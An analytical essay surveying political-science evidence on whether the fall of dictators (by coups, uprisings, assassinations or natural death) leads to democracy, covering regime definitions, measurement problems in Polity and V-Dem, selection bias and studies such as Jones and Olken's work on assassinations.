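# Does removing a dangerous ruler make things better? Evidence from revolutions and regime changes

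## Leaders, regimes and what would count as an improvement

Coups, uprisings, invasions, assassinations and lost elections have removed hundreds of authoritarian rulers since the Second World War. Political scientists have recorded what happened next, and economic historians have followed some of the countries for decades. We can use this evidence to test an assumption often made by people who set out to remove a ruler, that one person causes the harm and it will end when that person goes.

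The assumption that removing a dangerous ruler makes things better is sometimes plainly correct. A dictator who personally orders killings can't order any more once he is dead. But the assumption depends on three claims. The harm has to come from the ruler, and not from the army, party or secret police that carried out the orders. The successor has to behave better. And the removal must not do more harm than it prevents. Testing these claims requires first establishing what exactly was removed, what counts as better, and what would have happened to the country otherwise.

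### What can fall

"The dictatorship has fallen" can mean that a person lost power, that a regime ended, that the state stopped working, or that a long period of authoritarian rule ended. A ruler is easy to identify, but a regime is harder to define. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define it as the formal and informal rules that decide which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. The leadership group is the small set of people who make the most important decisions and whose support the dictator needs to stay in office. The definition includes informal rules because many dictatorships keep a constitution and hold elections that decide very little.

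Skaaning (2006), in *Political Regimes and Their Changes*, describes the state as a fairly permanent set of organisations that administer, enforce and judge, and that generally hold a monopoly on binding decisions in a territory. He adds that regimes usually outlast governments and states usually outlast regimes. Authoritarian rule can last longer than any one authoritarian regime, since one dictatorship may follow another for generations.

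Iran has been through most of the combinations. Geddes and colleagues count two regimes there since 1925, with no democratic interval. The first was the monarchy of Reza Shah Pahlavi. He lost his throne in 1941, when British and Soviet troops occupied the country, but the monarchy continued under his son, Mohammad Reza Shah. The revolution of 1979 ended the monarchy and put Shia clerics in charge. The new rulers arrested most of the shah's senior people who were still in the country. *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers, 2013), the manual of a widely used data set on political institutions, lists Iran in 1979 among the cases in which central authority collapsed completely before the new regime formed. Iran thus lost its leader, its regime and, for a time, its central authority all at once, but it remained under authoritarian rule.

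The clerical regime survived the death of its first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, in 1989, and so far it has survived the death of its second, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli airstrikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba took the post a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). By June the son had issued a dozen written messages in his father's confrontational style, according to *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an Agence France-Presse text published by Space War. He still held the post in early December, when Oghbai (2026) wrote *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials* for the website of an exiled opposition group.

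By the rules that Geddes and colleagues use, this looks like only a change of leader, because the successor comes from the old inner circle. But according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has led decision-making since the killing, and it is unclear how much power Mojtaba Khamenei has. If commanders have replaced clerics as the people who choose leaders and policy, the regime has changed too, even though the titles are the same.

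Researchers who confuse the fall of a leader, the fall of a regime and the end of authoritarian rule get wrong answers. Adam Przeworski and colleagues concluded in a respected study that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the study measured how long authoritarian rule lasted, so it could show only that crises fail to bring democracy. It did not count crises that replaced one dictatorship with another. On average a dictator lasts about seven years and a regime about twice as long. Treating the ruler's exit as the end of the regime therefore underestimates the durability of dictatorships by about half, while recording a breakdown only when democracy arrives overestimates it by 100 percent.

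Even with care, the line between a new leader and a new regime involves judgement. Geddes and colleagues record the end of a regime in three situations:

- an opponent of the incumbents wins a competitive election and actually takes office
- force removes the government, and a group with different rules for choosing leaders and policies replaces it
- the ruling group itself changes the rules so much that different people can now lead or decide.

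Under the second rule, where ethnicity is central to politics, a coup by officers from one ethnic group against a junta from another counts as a new regime, even if both juntas are equally repressive. Skaaning is wary of defining a regime too closely by who is in power, because the same coalition can govern under quite different rules. He would look at who holds power, how they get it, what they may do to citizens, and which other institutions can check them. The choice of definition affects any test of whether removing a ruler makes things better, because an ethnic coup can transform life for the two groups involved without changing the limits on government.

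### What can follow

Geddes and colleagues distinguish three outcomes when a dictator loses power. In the first, the regime survives. The Islamist militants who assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981 wanted to end the secular regime he led, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him, and the same leadership group kept governing. In the second, democracy follows. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 following weeks of protest, soldiers and civilians who had supported him helped move the country toward elections. In the third, a new dictatorship takes over, as in Iran in 1979. About half of all regime changes in their data are of this third kind.

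A fourth possible outcome is disorder without a central government. The three-way list omits it, but Geddes and colleagues code it separately in their yearly data, as they do foreign occupation and provisional governments overseeing a move to democracy. A scholar of dictatorships can reasonably leave out the years of anarchy, but someone deciding whether to remove a ruler has to consider them, because some of the worst results occur in those years.

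The outcome can also stay unsettled for a while after a ruler is removed. American forces captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with a 180-day mandate. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that the mandate was about to run out in July and that it was unclear what would come next. Rey Maté (2026) found in *Sin elecciones a la vista* that there were still no elections in sight more than eight months after the capture. So far the case most resembles a regime surviving under a new leader, though Washington has an unusual degree of influence over it.

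### How to tell whether things got better

Most statistical studies of institutions start from a democracy score. Polity, the data set described in the manual by Marshall and colleagues, has a scale from −10 (strongly autocratic) to +10 (strongly democratic). Coders give each country up to ten points for democracy and up to ten for autocracy, then subtract the second number from the first. Of the ten democracy points, four depend on limits to the chief executive's power, three on how competitive political participation is, two on whether the executive wins office in competitive elections, and one on how open that office is. A change of leader does not change the score if the pattern of authority stays the same. Scores in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret, according to the manual, because quite different mixtures of democratic and autocratic traits can produce the same number.

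Polity contains no data on civil liberties, but V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a newer project at the University of Gothenburg, does. Its staff ask country experts to rate many separate features and combine the ratings into indices, most of which run from 0 to 1. The indices can show smaller changes than Polity, but they rely more on expert judgement.

Polity's treatment of collapse is stranger, because a country's score can rise when its government falls apart. Polity's coders mark a complete breakdown of central authority with a special code, −77. Their example is Lebanon between 1978 and 1986, when civil war and foreign intervention at times reduced the government's reach to a few blocks of Beirut. Statistical analysis can't treat −77 as an ordinary score, so the version for studies over time converts it to a "neutral" 0. A dictatorship at −7 that disintegrates into civil war therefore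 gains seven points. The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes Polity, labels the same code "state failure" in the newer edition. Our World in Data, a website that republishes the scores, treats such years as missing. This removes the absurd gain, but an average over the remaining years then leaves out the collapses.

Transition years receive scores that fall on a straight line between the scores before and after the transition. In the manual's example, a country at −7 in 1957 and +5 in 1961 receives −4, −1 and +2 for the years between, whatever happened in them.

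Researchers also count civil wars, usually with a threshold of battle deaths. Some count deaths more broadly, but the figure in the data of Geddes and colleagues covers only deaths during the transition itself, so a bloodless coup that leads to a long war would still appear as a peaceful transition. Other measures are income per head and whether the next leader takes power by an established procedure. The latter is a useful sign of stability but a poor one of freedom, since Polity's coders put hereditary succession in the same "regulated" category as competitive elections.

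These measures can give very different results for the same event. In April 1975 the Khmer Rouge overthrew the government of Cambodia. Marshall and colleagues list this as a revolution after which the new regime had the same authority pattern as the old one, so on their scale little changed. Over the next four years the Khmer Rouge killed, starved or worked to death between one and a half and two million people. Iraq shows the opposite mismatch. Voters there took part in competitive elections in 2005, but by 2006 the country was in a sectarian civil war. Whether Iraq had "improved" by then depends on how much weight one gives to the elections and to the violence, a value judgment that can't be made from data alone.

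Whether removing a ruler counts as an improvement also depends on when one measures the result. Geddes and colleagues record which kind of government comes next. *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), an NBER summary of work by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, reports on moves toward democracy in the year after an attempt on an autocrat's life. Polity's coders may treat a score as tentative for up to five years after a major change, and studies of income can cover decades. A short study period can miss the most important changes. Fidel Castro's rebels drove out Fulgencio Batista in January 1959, and Castro soon installed a provisional president. He did not declare himself a Marxist-Leninist and announce a single unified party until December 1961. Tunisia, the hopeful case of 2011, looked like a success for ten years, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in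 2021 and began to rule by decree.

### Better than what?

Even with perfect measures, researchers could not observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the ruler stayed. Comparing a country with its own past is a poor substitute, because the economy might have been about to collapse anyway, or the ruler might have been about to start a war.

Comparing countries that lost their rulers with countries that kept them is tempting, but it has a trap of its own. Imagine 200 dictatorships. Half are fragile, with a 50 percent chance of civil war over the next five years, and half are solid, with a 10 percent chance. Assume that removing the ruler has no effect on these odds at all. Rulers fall more often in fragile countries, say in 80 of the 100 fragile ones and 20 of the 100 solid ones. The expected numbers are then:

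| | Fragile countries | Solid countries | Civil wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler falls | 80, of which 40 have a war | 20, of which 2 have a war | 42 in 100 |
| Ruler stays | 20, of which 10 have a war | 80, of which 8 have a war | 18 in 100 |

In the table, removal seems to more than double the risk of war, even though it has no effect. The whole gap comes from selection, because the countries where rulers fell were already different beforehand. Selection can even hide a benefit. If removal cut the risk in fragile countries from 50 to 40 percent, the top row would show 34 wars in 100, still nearly twice the figure for countries that kept their rulers.

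The bias can also run the other way. If rulers tend to step down where the economy is healthy and the opposition moderate, removal will look better than it is. Statisticians can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as income or past conflict. To get round this, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed an autocrat with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so the two groups of countries should be similar in other respects.

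"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" finds that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year if an assassination attempt killed its autocrat than if the attempt failed. This suggests that removal helps on average, but it is much less encouraging about whether removal helps reliably. In a hundred countries where the assassin succeeds, roughly thirteen more would move toward democracy than if he had missed. In most of the others, the killing may make no difference on this measure, and a few might end up far worse without the average turning negative. A group with one country and one attempt can't count on the average result, so it should consider how bad the worst outcomes are and whether anyone can recover from them.

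A third question is whether removing a particular ruler was better than leaving him in place. Good or bad results afterwards don't answer it. Removal may have been the right choice even if it ended in civil war, if the ruler was preparing a bigger one. It may have achieved nothing despite a decade of growth afterwards, if the ruler was dying and reformers were next in line. There are also several alternatives to compare, since a ruler left in place might die in office, negotiate his exit or face a stronger opposition five years later. Counts of past cases show how often each outcome followed removal, which mostly helps to judge how reliably removal improves things. Comparisons that exploit luck can estimate the average effect of removing rulers rather than leaving them in place. For a single country, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, and historians can only argue about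 it from what they know of the ruler, his likely successors and the plans they left behind.

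## How often the fall of a dictator leads to democracy

Most dictators who have lost power since the Second World War have been replaced by another dictator. The main evidence comes from a data set by Geddes and colleagues, which tracks the end of regimes as well as the departure of leaders. It covers 280 authoritarian regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It records when each regime began and ended, how it lost power, how many people died as it fell, and what kind of government came next.

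Because the coders recorded a regime's fall separately from its result, the data include breakdowns that barely changed a country's democracy score, such as General Idi Amin's overthrow of Uganda's civilian president Milton Obote in 1971. The count also depends on how finely the coders divide one regime from the next. Serving or former army officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, and Geddes and colleagues identify three regimes in those years: a general's alliance with civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders, and a colonel's personal rule. A coder who considered only whether the leader had ever served in the military would identify one. This simpler rule misses some breakdowns that led to new dictatorships, so it would make democracy look like a more common result of a dictatorship's fall.

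### A hundred departing dictators

About 45 percent of leadership changes in dictatorships also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to a new dictatorship. For 100 dictators leaving office, this works out roughly as follows:

- 55 hand power to someone from the same leadership group, and the regime survives
- 45 lose power together with their regime
- of those 45, at least 23 make way for a new dictatorship and at most 22 for democracy.

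Some of the 100 left office through routine handovers rather than being overthrown. In Mexico in the 1940s, for example, General Manuel Ávila Camacho handed power to his chosen successor, Miguel Alemán, and the ruling party stayed in power. Such handovers raise the number of surviving regimes, so 55 percent is not the chance that a regime would survive a coup or an uprising.

Outcomes also vary widely between kinds of dictatorship. Leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5 percent of monarchs lose their thrones in a given year, but only about 2 percent of monarchies end, so the royal family usually stays in power when a king is removed. Each year, 16 to 20 percent of military rulers and about 13 percent of military regimes fall. In personalist dictatorships, where no strong party or unified army constrains the ruler, rulers and regimes fall at nearly the same rate, so removing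 the dictator usually ends the regime.

Monarchies aside, the collapse of a dictatorship has led to democracy least often where one man held most of the power, although this is also where removing one man works best in a narrow sense.

### Personal rule, force and bloodshed

Over the whole period from 1946 to 2010, democracy was the likelier result only when a military regime broke down. After the fall of a dominant party, meaning a ruling party with real control over policy and appointments, another dictatorship was somewhat more likely than democracy. After a personalist dictatorship, it was more likely still. The odds improved everywhere after 1990, but the order stayed the same. Geddes and colleagues also recorded what happened to the dictators themselves:

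| | Dominant party | Military | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns in 1990–2010 that led to democracy | about two-thirds | more than two-thirds | about half |
| Breakdowns that involved force, 1946–2010 | over 60% | under half | over 80% |
| Rulers who escaped exile, prison and death when a new dictatorship followed | 36% | 37% | 16% |
| Rulers who escaped them when democracy followed | 80% | 63% | 36% |

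The last two rows may help explain the pattern. A party boss who agrees to elections has a good chance of a quiet retirement, and he leaves behind a party that can defend the deal. A personalist dictator will probably end up in exile, in prison or dead even if democracy follows, because his regime has no strong institution that would outlive him and enforce a promise of immunity. He therefore has good reason to refuse to negotiate, so force is the main way to remove him. Geddes and colleagues conclude that cutting aid might push a junta or a ruling party toward elections, but that a personalist dictator would probably also need an offer of safe exile.

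They don't claim to have shown that this is the cause. Personalist rule might arise in countries where democracy already had poor prospects, or it might wreck the courts, parties and associations that a democracy needs. For someone planning a removal, a negotiated exit could improve the odds if the problem is how such rulers leave, but the manner of exit matters much less if the problem is the condition of the country.

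The contrast between forced and unforced exits is the largest in the data. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. Breakdowns without any deaths also led to democracy more often than deadly ones.

I think the gap between forced and unforced exits looks more impressive than it is.

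Under the coding rules, one way a regime can end is for an opponent to win a competitive election and take office. This is very close to the definition of a democratic transition, so the three-quarters figure is partly a result of how the coders sorted the cases. Geddes and colleagues also did not adjust for income, past conflict or anything else that might affect both how a regime falls and what follows.

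In their figures on personalist dictatorships, force ended nearly all the regimes that gave way to a new dictatorship, but also about two-thirds of those that gave way to democracy. If opponents had ruled out force in every case, they would have avoided many of the new dictatorships but also lost most of the transitions to democracy, unless the rulers had later left by other means.

Democracy has followed least often when the fallen ruler was a monarch. Of eight countries where a ruling monarchy ended after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy, after a king agreed to constitutional limits in 1991 and again in 2006. The overthrow of the king led to long civil wars in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. In Libya it led to the rule of Muammar Gaddafi, and in Iraq to a series of coup leaders and eventually Saddam Hussein. Geddes and colleagues write that the removal of monarchs has "arguably left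 most people worse off". That may be right, but eight countries is a small sample, and nobody knows how the kings would have ruled had they stayed.

### After the Cold War

Democracy has followed the fall of dictatorships more often since the Cold War ended than it did before. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar rise with different data. After 1989, dictatorships became democracies at a higher rate, and there were fewer years in which none did.

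Even the collapse of communism, an unusually favourable moment, had mixed results. Geddes and colleagues trace the 16 countries that were communist in 1988. Five ceased to exist within a few years, Afghanistan fell to warlords, five democratized, and in the other five the communist regime survived. Of the new states, twelve became democracies at once, though two of those didn't last long, and nine became dictatorships, including Belarus, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan. Overall, 61 percent of the transitions after the old regimes collapsed led to democracy. Many of the countries also went through civil wars.

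The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010, is a small test of such base rates. From the record since 1990, Geddes and colleagues estimated a 67 percent chance of democracy for Tunisia and Egypt, where a dominant party had ruled, and 50 percent for Libya and Yemen, where one man had. Those odds imply two or three democracies among the four countries. Only Tunisia became a democracy, and its democracy lasted a decade. If the odds were right and the four cases independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of getting one democracy or none, so the outcome does little to refute the estimates. Geddes and colleagues had also warned that force and bloodshed would make the true chances lower than these figures.

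A count that starts later is less encouraging. In *The stubbornness of authoritarianism* (2019), Del Panta examined each of 32 breakdowns of authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2015 and classified 21 of them, about two-thirds, as transitions to a new dictatorship. He used his own classification of regimes, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with those of Geddes and colleagues. But a decline in how often breakdowns led to democracy could also plausibly explain the difference, since their post-1990 figures include the 1990s and his don't.

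The closest thing to an update for the years since then is a V-Dem data set, republished by Our World in Data (2026), that now runs to 2025. It tracks sustained movements toward or away from democracy rather than the fall of dictators. Of the 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, only about 32 percent led to a change of regime. Some of the rest could not have done so, because a democracy was becoming more democratic or a dictatorship harsher, but many stopped partway. In Sudan, an uprising that began in 2018 brought down Omar al-Bashir and won a promise of democracy, but in 2021 the army dissolved the council that was supposed to oversee the transition.

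### Peaceful campaigns and armed ones

Whether a dictator's fall leads to democracy may depend on how he is removed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the best-known case for peaceful methods in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared mass campaigns around the world and found that nonviolent ones were almost twice as likely as violent ones to achieve their stated aims. But a campaign to drive out a ruler counts as a success if he falls, whatever government comes next. Mauricio Rivera Celestino and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2013) therefore looked at transitions to democracy. They found that peaceful campaigns made such transitions more likely, but found little evidence that armed campaigns did.

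The usual explanation is that a peaceful campaign needs many people, so it tends to bring together groups that don't trust one another. None of them can easily take over alone, so elections become an acceptable compromise. An armed movement concentrates power in a military hierarchy, and its commanders are still armed after the old ruler has gone.

In *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (2016), Bayer, Bethke and Lambach examined how long new democracies last. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live, and matched democracies with similar characteristics but different origins. They argue that habits of cooperation carry over from the campaign into the new government. According to *Nonviolent Resistance Creates Strong Democracies*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article, they studied 112 democracies that replaced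 dictatorships between 1955 and 2006. Peaceful resistance during the transition cut the risk of democratic breakdown by more than half. Median survival was 47 years after peaceful campaigns and five years after violent ones.

The 47-year estimate warrants some caution because the study covered only 51 years, and a democracy founded in 1986 could contribute at most 20 years of evidence. The estimate for long-lasting democracies rests on a few older ones. The comparison also includes only countries that had become democracies, so it leaves out every peaceful campaign that brought down one dictator but led to another. Someone planning a campaign needs to know the chance of reaching democracy as well as the chance of keeping it.

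Bethke and Pinckney later studied the quality of the resulting democracies. They used V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which combines elected government, fair elections, free expression, freedom of association and the right to vote. They compared the change in each country's score with the change in similar countries that had made the transition another way. Transitions that began with peaceful resistance produced better democracies. Comparing changes removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant, such as geography, but not the effect of something that changed at the same time, such as a foreign patron abandoning the dictator.

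Dahl and colleagues have now given reason to doubt that the benefit of mass protest is permanent. Their data cover 1900 to 2019 and include campaigns of at least 1,000 people who demanded more democracy. For each dictatorship in each year, they estimated the probability of a transition:

Pr(democracy this year, given dictatorship last year) = f(θ × campaign + β × other factors)

Here "campaign" is 1 if a campaign is under way or ended within the past two years, and 0 otherwise. The other factors are income per head, population and the country's years under authoritarian rule. The logistic function f turns the sum into a probability. The main number of interest is θ, which measures how strongly campaigns are associated with transitions. Earlier researchers generally assumed that θ was the same every year.

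When Dahl and colleagues estimate a single θ for the whole period, they get the familiar result that campaigns are associated with more transitions. The association is somewhat stronger for peaceful campaigns, and there is none for violent ones. When they let θ vary over time, it is close to zero for most of the twentieth century. It becomes clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaks just before 2000, and is no longer distinguishable from zero by about 2014. Chenoweth's own figures also show a recent drop in the success rate of nonviolent campaigns, from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010.

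A flexible curve will always show some bumps, so Dahl and colleagues checked whether the peak was real. They used the Akaike Information Criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Letting the effect of campaigns vary over time improved the score by 17.4 points, while no other single change improved it by more than 5. They also changed the outcomes of randomly chosen campaigns in the data. More than 20 successful campaigns from the peak period had to be recoded as failures before the peak noticeably flattened. The later decline is less certain, because recoding about ten failures after 2010 as transitions would substantially weaken it.

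For most of the twentieth century, dictators who faced mass campaigns were more likely to lose office, but democracy rarely followed. In the next period, these campaigns often led to democracy. Around 2010, the link between mass campaigns and dictators losing office also faded, and dictators have mostly held on to power since.

### Coups and crowds in the capital

Researchers disagree about whether coups promote democracy, partly because they have asked different questions. In *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), Derpanopoulos, Frantz, Geddes and Wright examined which governments followed coups against dictators and how they treated citizens. Democracy sometimes followed, but new dictatorships did more often, and state violence rose. In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016), Thyne and Powell compared countries with and without coups between 1950 and 2008 and concluded that coups made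 democratization more likely, especially in countries that otherwise had little chance of it.

Both findings can be true. If 2 percent of dictatorships became democracies within a few years without a coup, and 10 percent did so after one, a coup would make democracy five times as likely, but 90 percent of coups would still not lead to it. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors describe what usually follows a coup, while Thyne and Powell estimate how much a coup changes the chance of democracy. The selection effect again weakens Thyne and Powell's estimate, because officers tend to strike when a dictator is already in trouble and might have fallen or made concessions anyway.

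Thyne and Powell argue that coup leaders want legitimacy and economic growth, and that holding elections quickly helps them get both. But an election after a coup may leave the coup's leader in power. In Gabon, soldiers ousted President Ali Bongo in August 2023, and the general who led them, Brice Oligui Nguema, won the presidential election of April 2025.

Coups and uprisings also overlap. Dahl and colleagues find that from 1945 until the mid-1990s, attempted coups were more common where there had been mass protest. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* looks at 36 peaceful revolts since 1945 that brought down a regime, and compares the army's role with the level of democracy five and ten years later. In most of them the protesters could win only if the army let them. The less the army had to do with toppling the regime, the more democratic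 the country tended to become. The measures are crude, as the paper acknowledges, and armies may step in where civilian groups are too weak to govern. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish between peaceful uprisings according to the army's role. After mass protests in Egypt in 2011, the generals took power from Hosni Mubarak, and in 2013 they removed his elected successor.

In *The Revolutionary City* (2022), a study of how revolution moved from the countryside to the capital, Mark Beissinger gives another reason why the results can disappoint. He argues that urban revolts can assemble huge crowds in days, but that the people in them often agree on little except that the ruler must go. This complicates the optimistic account of broad coalitions, because a coalition too varied for any one group to dominate may also be too divided to govern or to resist an army that has stayed intact.

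### Did peaceful campaigns have an easier start?

Peaceful campaigns may only appear to promote democracy because people launch them where democracy was already likely. A country with an educated middle class, independent unions and a hesitant dictator may produce both peaceful protests and a working democracy, and the protests might contribute nothing to that outcome.

The evidence doesn't support the objection that peaceful protest succeeded in the 1980s and 1990s because it took place in richer countries. Dahl and colleagues find that dictatorships with campaigns in those decades were, if anything, poorer than those without. In the 2010s, when campaigns were failing, the countries that had them were richer on average than the rest. None of these three gaps is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they don't show that campaigns took place where success was harder either. Income is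 a rough guide, since eastern Europe in 1989 had better schools and stronger states than its income would suggest. But the peak in success remains when Dahl and colleagues leave out Europe, and the later decline remains when they leave out the Middle East and North Africa.

Changes in the protest campaigns don't seem to explain when they succeeded either. During the most successful years, campaigns became smaller on average, drew on fewer social groups and were less likely to have coordinated leadership. Physical repression is also a poor explanation for the recent failures, since it was lower in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1980s.

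A harder version of the objection is that whether a campaign counts as peaceful depends partly on what the regime does. The Syrian and Libyan uprisings of 2011 began with peaceful protests and turned into wars after the governments attacked the demonstrators. A researcher who classifies campaigns by how they ended will count these two as armed. The peaceful group will then keep the cases in which soldiers held back, and in those cases the regime was more likely to give way. Dahl and colleagues point out that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change the conclusions of comparisons between peaceful and violent ones. Their main analysis avoids this problem by combining the two types, but it can't show whether a movement would do better to take up arms.

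Timing is the most important clue that peaceful protest does not produce democracy on its own, since it led to democracy more often around 1990 than around 1965 or 2015. Dahl and colleagues suspect that events abroad changed what the people around the dictator had to gain by abandoning him. The United States pushed Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, into early elections, and his supporters deserted him in 1986 when it became clear that it would no longer protect him. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union weakened communist parties elsewhere, and lenders made some African governments open up politically in return for loans. Later, Western governments worried more about terrorism than about elections, and China offered dictators money without asking for reform.

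This explanation fits the dates, but Dahl and colleagues only suggest it and have not tested it. If it is right, the objection is half true. Protest may have made a difference in the 1980s and 1990s, but only where the ruler's allies already had reasons to accept democracy. Even a peaceful movement can't expect the success rates of 1990 against a dictator with loyal officers and a dependable foreign patron.

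## When only the leader is removed

A dictator who falls to a coup or an uprising has usually lost many of his supporters already, so it is hard to tell how much difference his departure itself makes. The effect is easier to see when an assassination, a heart attack or a foreign raid removes the ruler but leaves his ministers, generals and party in place. If one person is the source of the harm, conditions should improve even with the rest of the regime intact.

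Countries move toward democracy more often when an assassin kills an autocrat than when the assassin fails, but when dictators die of natural causes, their regimes nearly always survive. These findings seem to conflict but are compatible, and they help explain what followed the removal of Nicolás Maduro and Ali Khamenei in 2026.

### Hits and misses

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) collected reports of assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They considered only the most powerful person in each country. They left out coups in which a group killed the head of state to seize power, because no one can separate the effect of the death from the effect of the new government. That left 298 attempts. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died.

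Jones and Olken then set aside the attempts in which no one fired a shot or set off a bomb, and compared the 59 attacks that killed a leader with the 192 that leaders survived. Once a shot is fired or a bomb goes off, whether the leader dies depends largely on aim and timing. Their example is Adolf Hitler, who left a Munich beer hall in November 1939 thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Germany's army, economy and ruling party would have been the same that evening if the bomb had killed him.

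Jones and Olken also checked that luck decided which leaders died. NBER reports that survival was largely unrelated to the country's situation or the details of the attack, except that guns killed more often than bombs. Countries where people shoot at leaders may differ from those where they plant explosives, so a fair comparison has to account for the weapon.

The rise of 13 percentage points in moves toward democracy comes from this comparison. Jones and Olken also found that later changes of leader were 19 percentage points more likely to follow the country's own rules after an autocrat's death than after a failed attempt. Both differences were still visible ten or more years later. Those rules may be undemocratic, but a country that follows them is at least no longer routinely changing leaders by coup.

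Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. This makes sense if leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints. A democracy has a procedure for replacing a dead president, while an autocrat may have spent years making sure that no such procedure works.

The estimate rests on so few cases that a handful of unusual ones could change it a lot. Even if all 59 dead leaders had been autocrats, 13 percentage points would amount to fewer than eight countries. The average also includes some deaths that set a country back. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881, on the day he had approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on legislation. His son dropped the plan and ruled more harshly.

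Successful assassinations tended to make small conflicts worse and may have ended large ones sooner. One possible reading is that a leader who is already fighting a full-scale war may be the main obstacle to peace, whereas in a smaller conflict his death gives armed groups an opening. The evidence that assassinations shorten large wars is weaker, and Jones and Olken mention only the effect on small conflicts in the abstract of their published article. A planner who cares about lives as well as institutions would have to weigh these effects on war alongside the gain in democracy.

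### What an attempt can be expected to achieve

None of this shows that trying to kill an autocrat makes democracy more likely. Jones and Olken compare successful attempts with failed ones, but someone deciding whether to act needs to know how an attempt compares with doing nothing. About three-quarters of attackers who use their weapon fail to kill the leader, so if failures make matters worse, they can cancel the benefit of the successes.

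The point is easier to see with some algebra. Let *s* be the effect of a successful attempt on the chance of a move toward democracy in the following year, compared with no attempt at all, and let *f* be the effect of a failed one. The comparison of hits and misses gives only the gap between them:

s − f = 13 percentage points

The same gap could mean that success helps by 13 points and failure does nothing, or that success does nothing and failure hurts by 13. An attempt succeeds with probability p = 59/251, or about 0.235, so the expected effect of making one is:

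p × s + (1 − p) × f = 13p + f ≈ 3.1 + f

So even if a failed attempt does no harm, the expected gain is about 3 points rather than 13. The gain disappears if a failed attempt lowers the chance of democracy by about 3 points.

| Effect of a failed attempt | Implied effect of a successful one | Expected effect of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13 | +3.1 |
| −1 | +12 | +2.1 |
| −3 | +10 | about 0 |
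| −5 | +8 | −1.9 |

Jones and Olken estimated the effects of success and failure separately to find out which row is closest to the truth. They used propensity-score matching, which estimates from a country's measured characteristics how likely an attempt was in a given year, then compares countries that had an attempt with countries that were about equally likely to have one but didn't. According to NBER, successes had a much bigger effect than failures, and there were some signs that failures made democratization somewhat less likely, perhaps because the surviving autocrat used the attack as a reason to crack down on the opposition.

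An attempt breaks even only if success does about three and a quarter times as much good as failure does harm. "Much bigger" probably means at least that, which would put the expected effect of an attempt between zero and 3 points. This result is much less certain than the 13-point gap, because chance decides whether a bullet hits but not whether someone shoots. Assassins may strike when a regime is already weakening, or when it has just closed off every peaceful route, and matching may miss such differences.

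The success rate is also probably too high for this purpose. It includes attacks on democratic leaders, who may be easier or harder to kill. It also leaves out the 47 attempts in which the attacker never used the weapon. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 20 percent and the expected effect to 2.6 + f. Plots that the police broke up before anyone reached the leader may never have made the newspapers, although they can lead to the same arrests.

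The historical estimate can't simply be scaled up for a government, even though precise weapons and good intelligence would make its odds look better than a lone gunman's. A foreign state that kills a ruler may provoke reactions that a lone gunman does not, including a war.

### Dictators who died in office

Most autocrats who die in office have no assassin to thank for it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined all 79 who died of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Frantz had also helped to build the data set on regime breakdowns, so "regime" has the same meaning here as in the counts of fallen dictatorships. She and Kendall-Taylor set out the figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, where they compare these deaths with all the other ways in which dictators lose power:

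| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime ended, new dictatorship | 70% | 54% |
| If the regime ended, democracy | 30% | 46% |

The regime was gone by the following year in about ten of the 79 cases, and democracy replaced it in about three of those ten. Democracy therefore followed roughly 4 percent of deaths, compared with about 26 percent of other exits.

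Uzbekistan is typical. When President Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after ruling since independence, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to succeed him. The elite ignored this rule and the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead, but the regime survived with little disruption.

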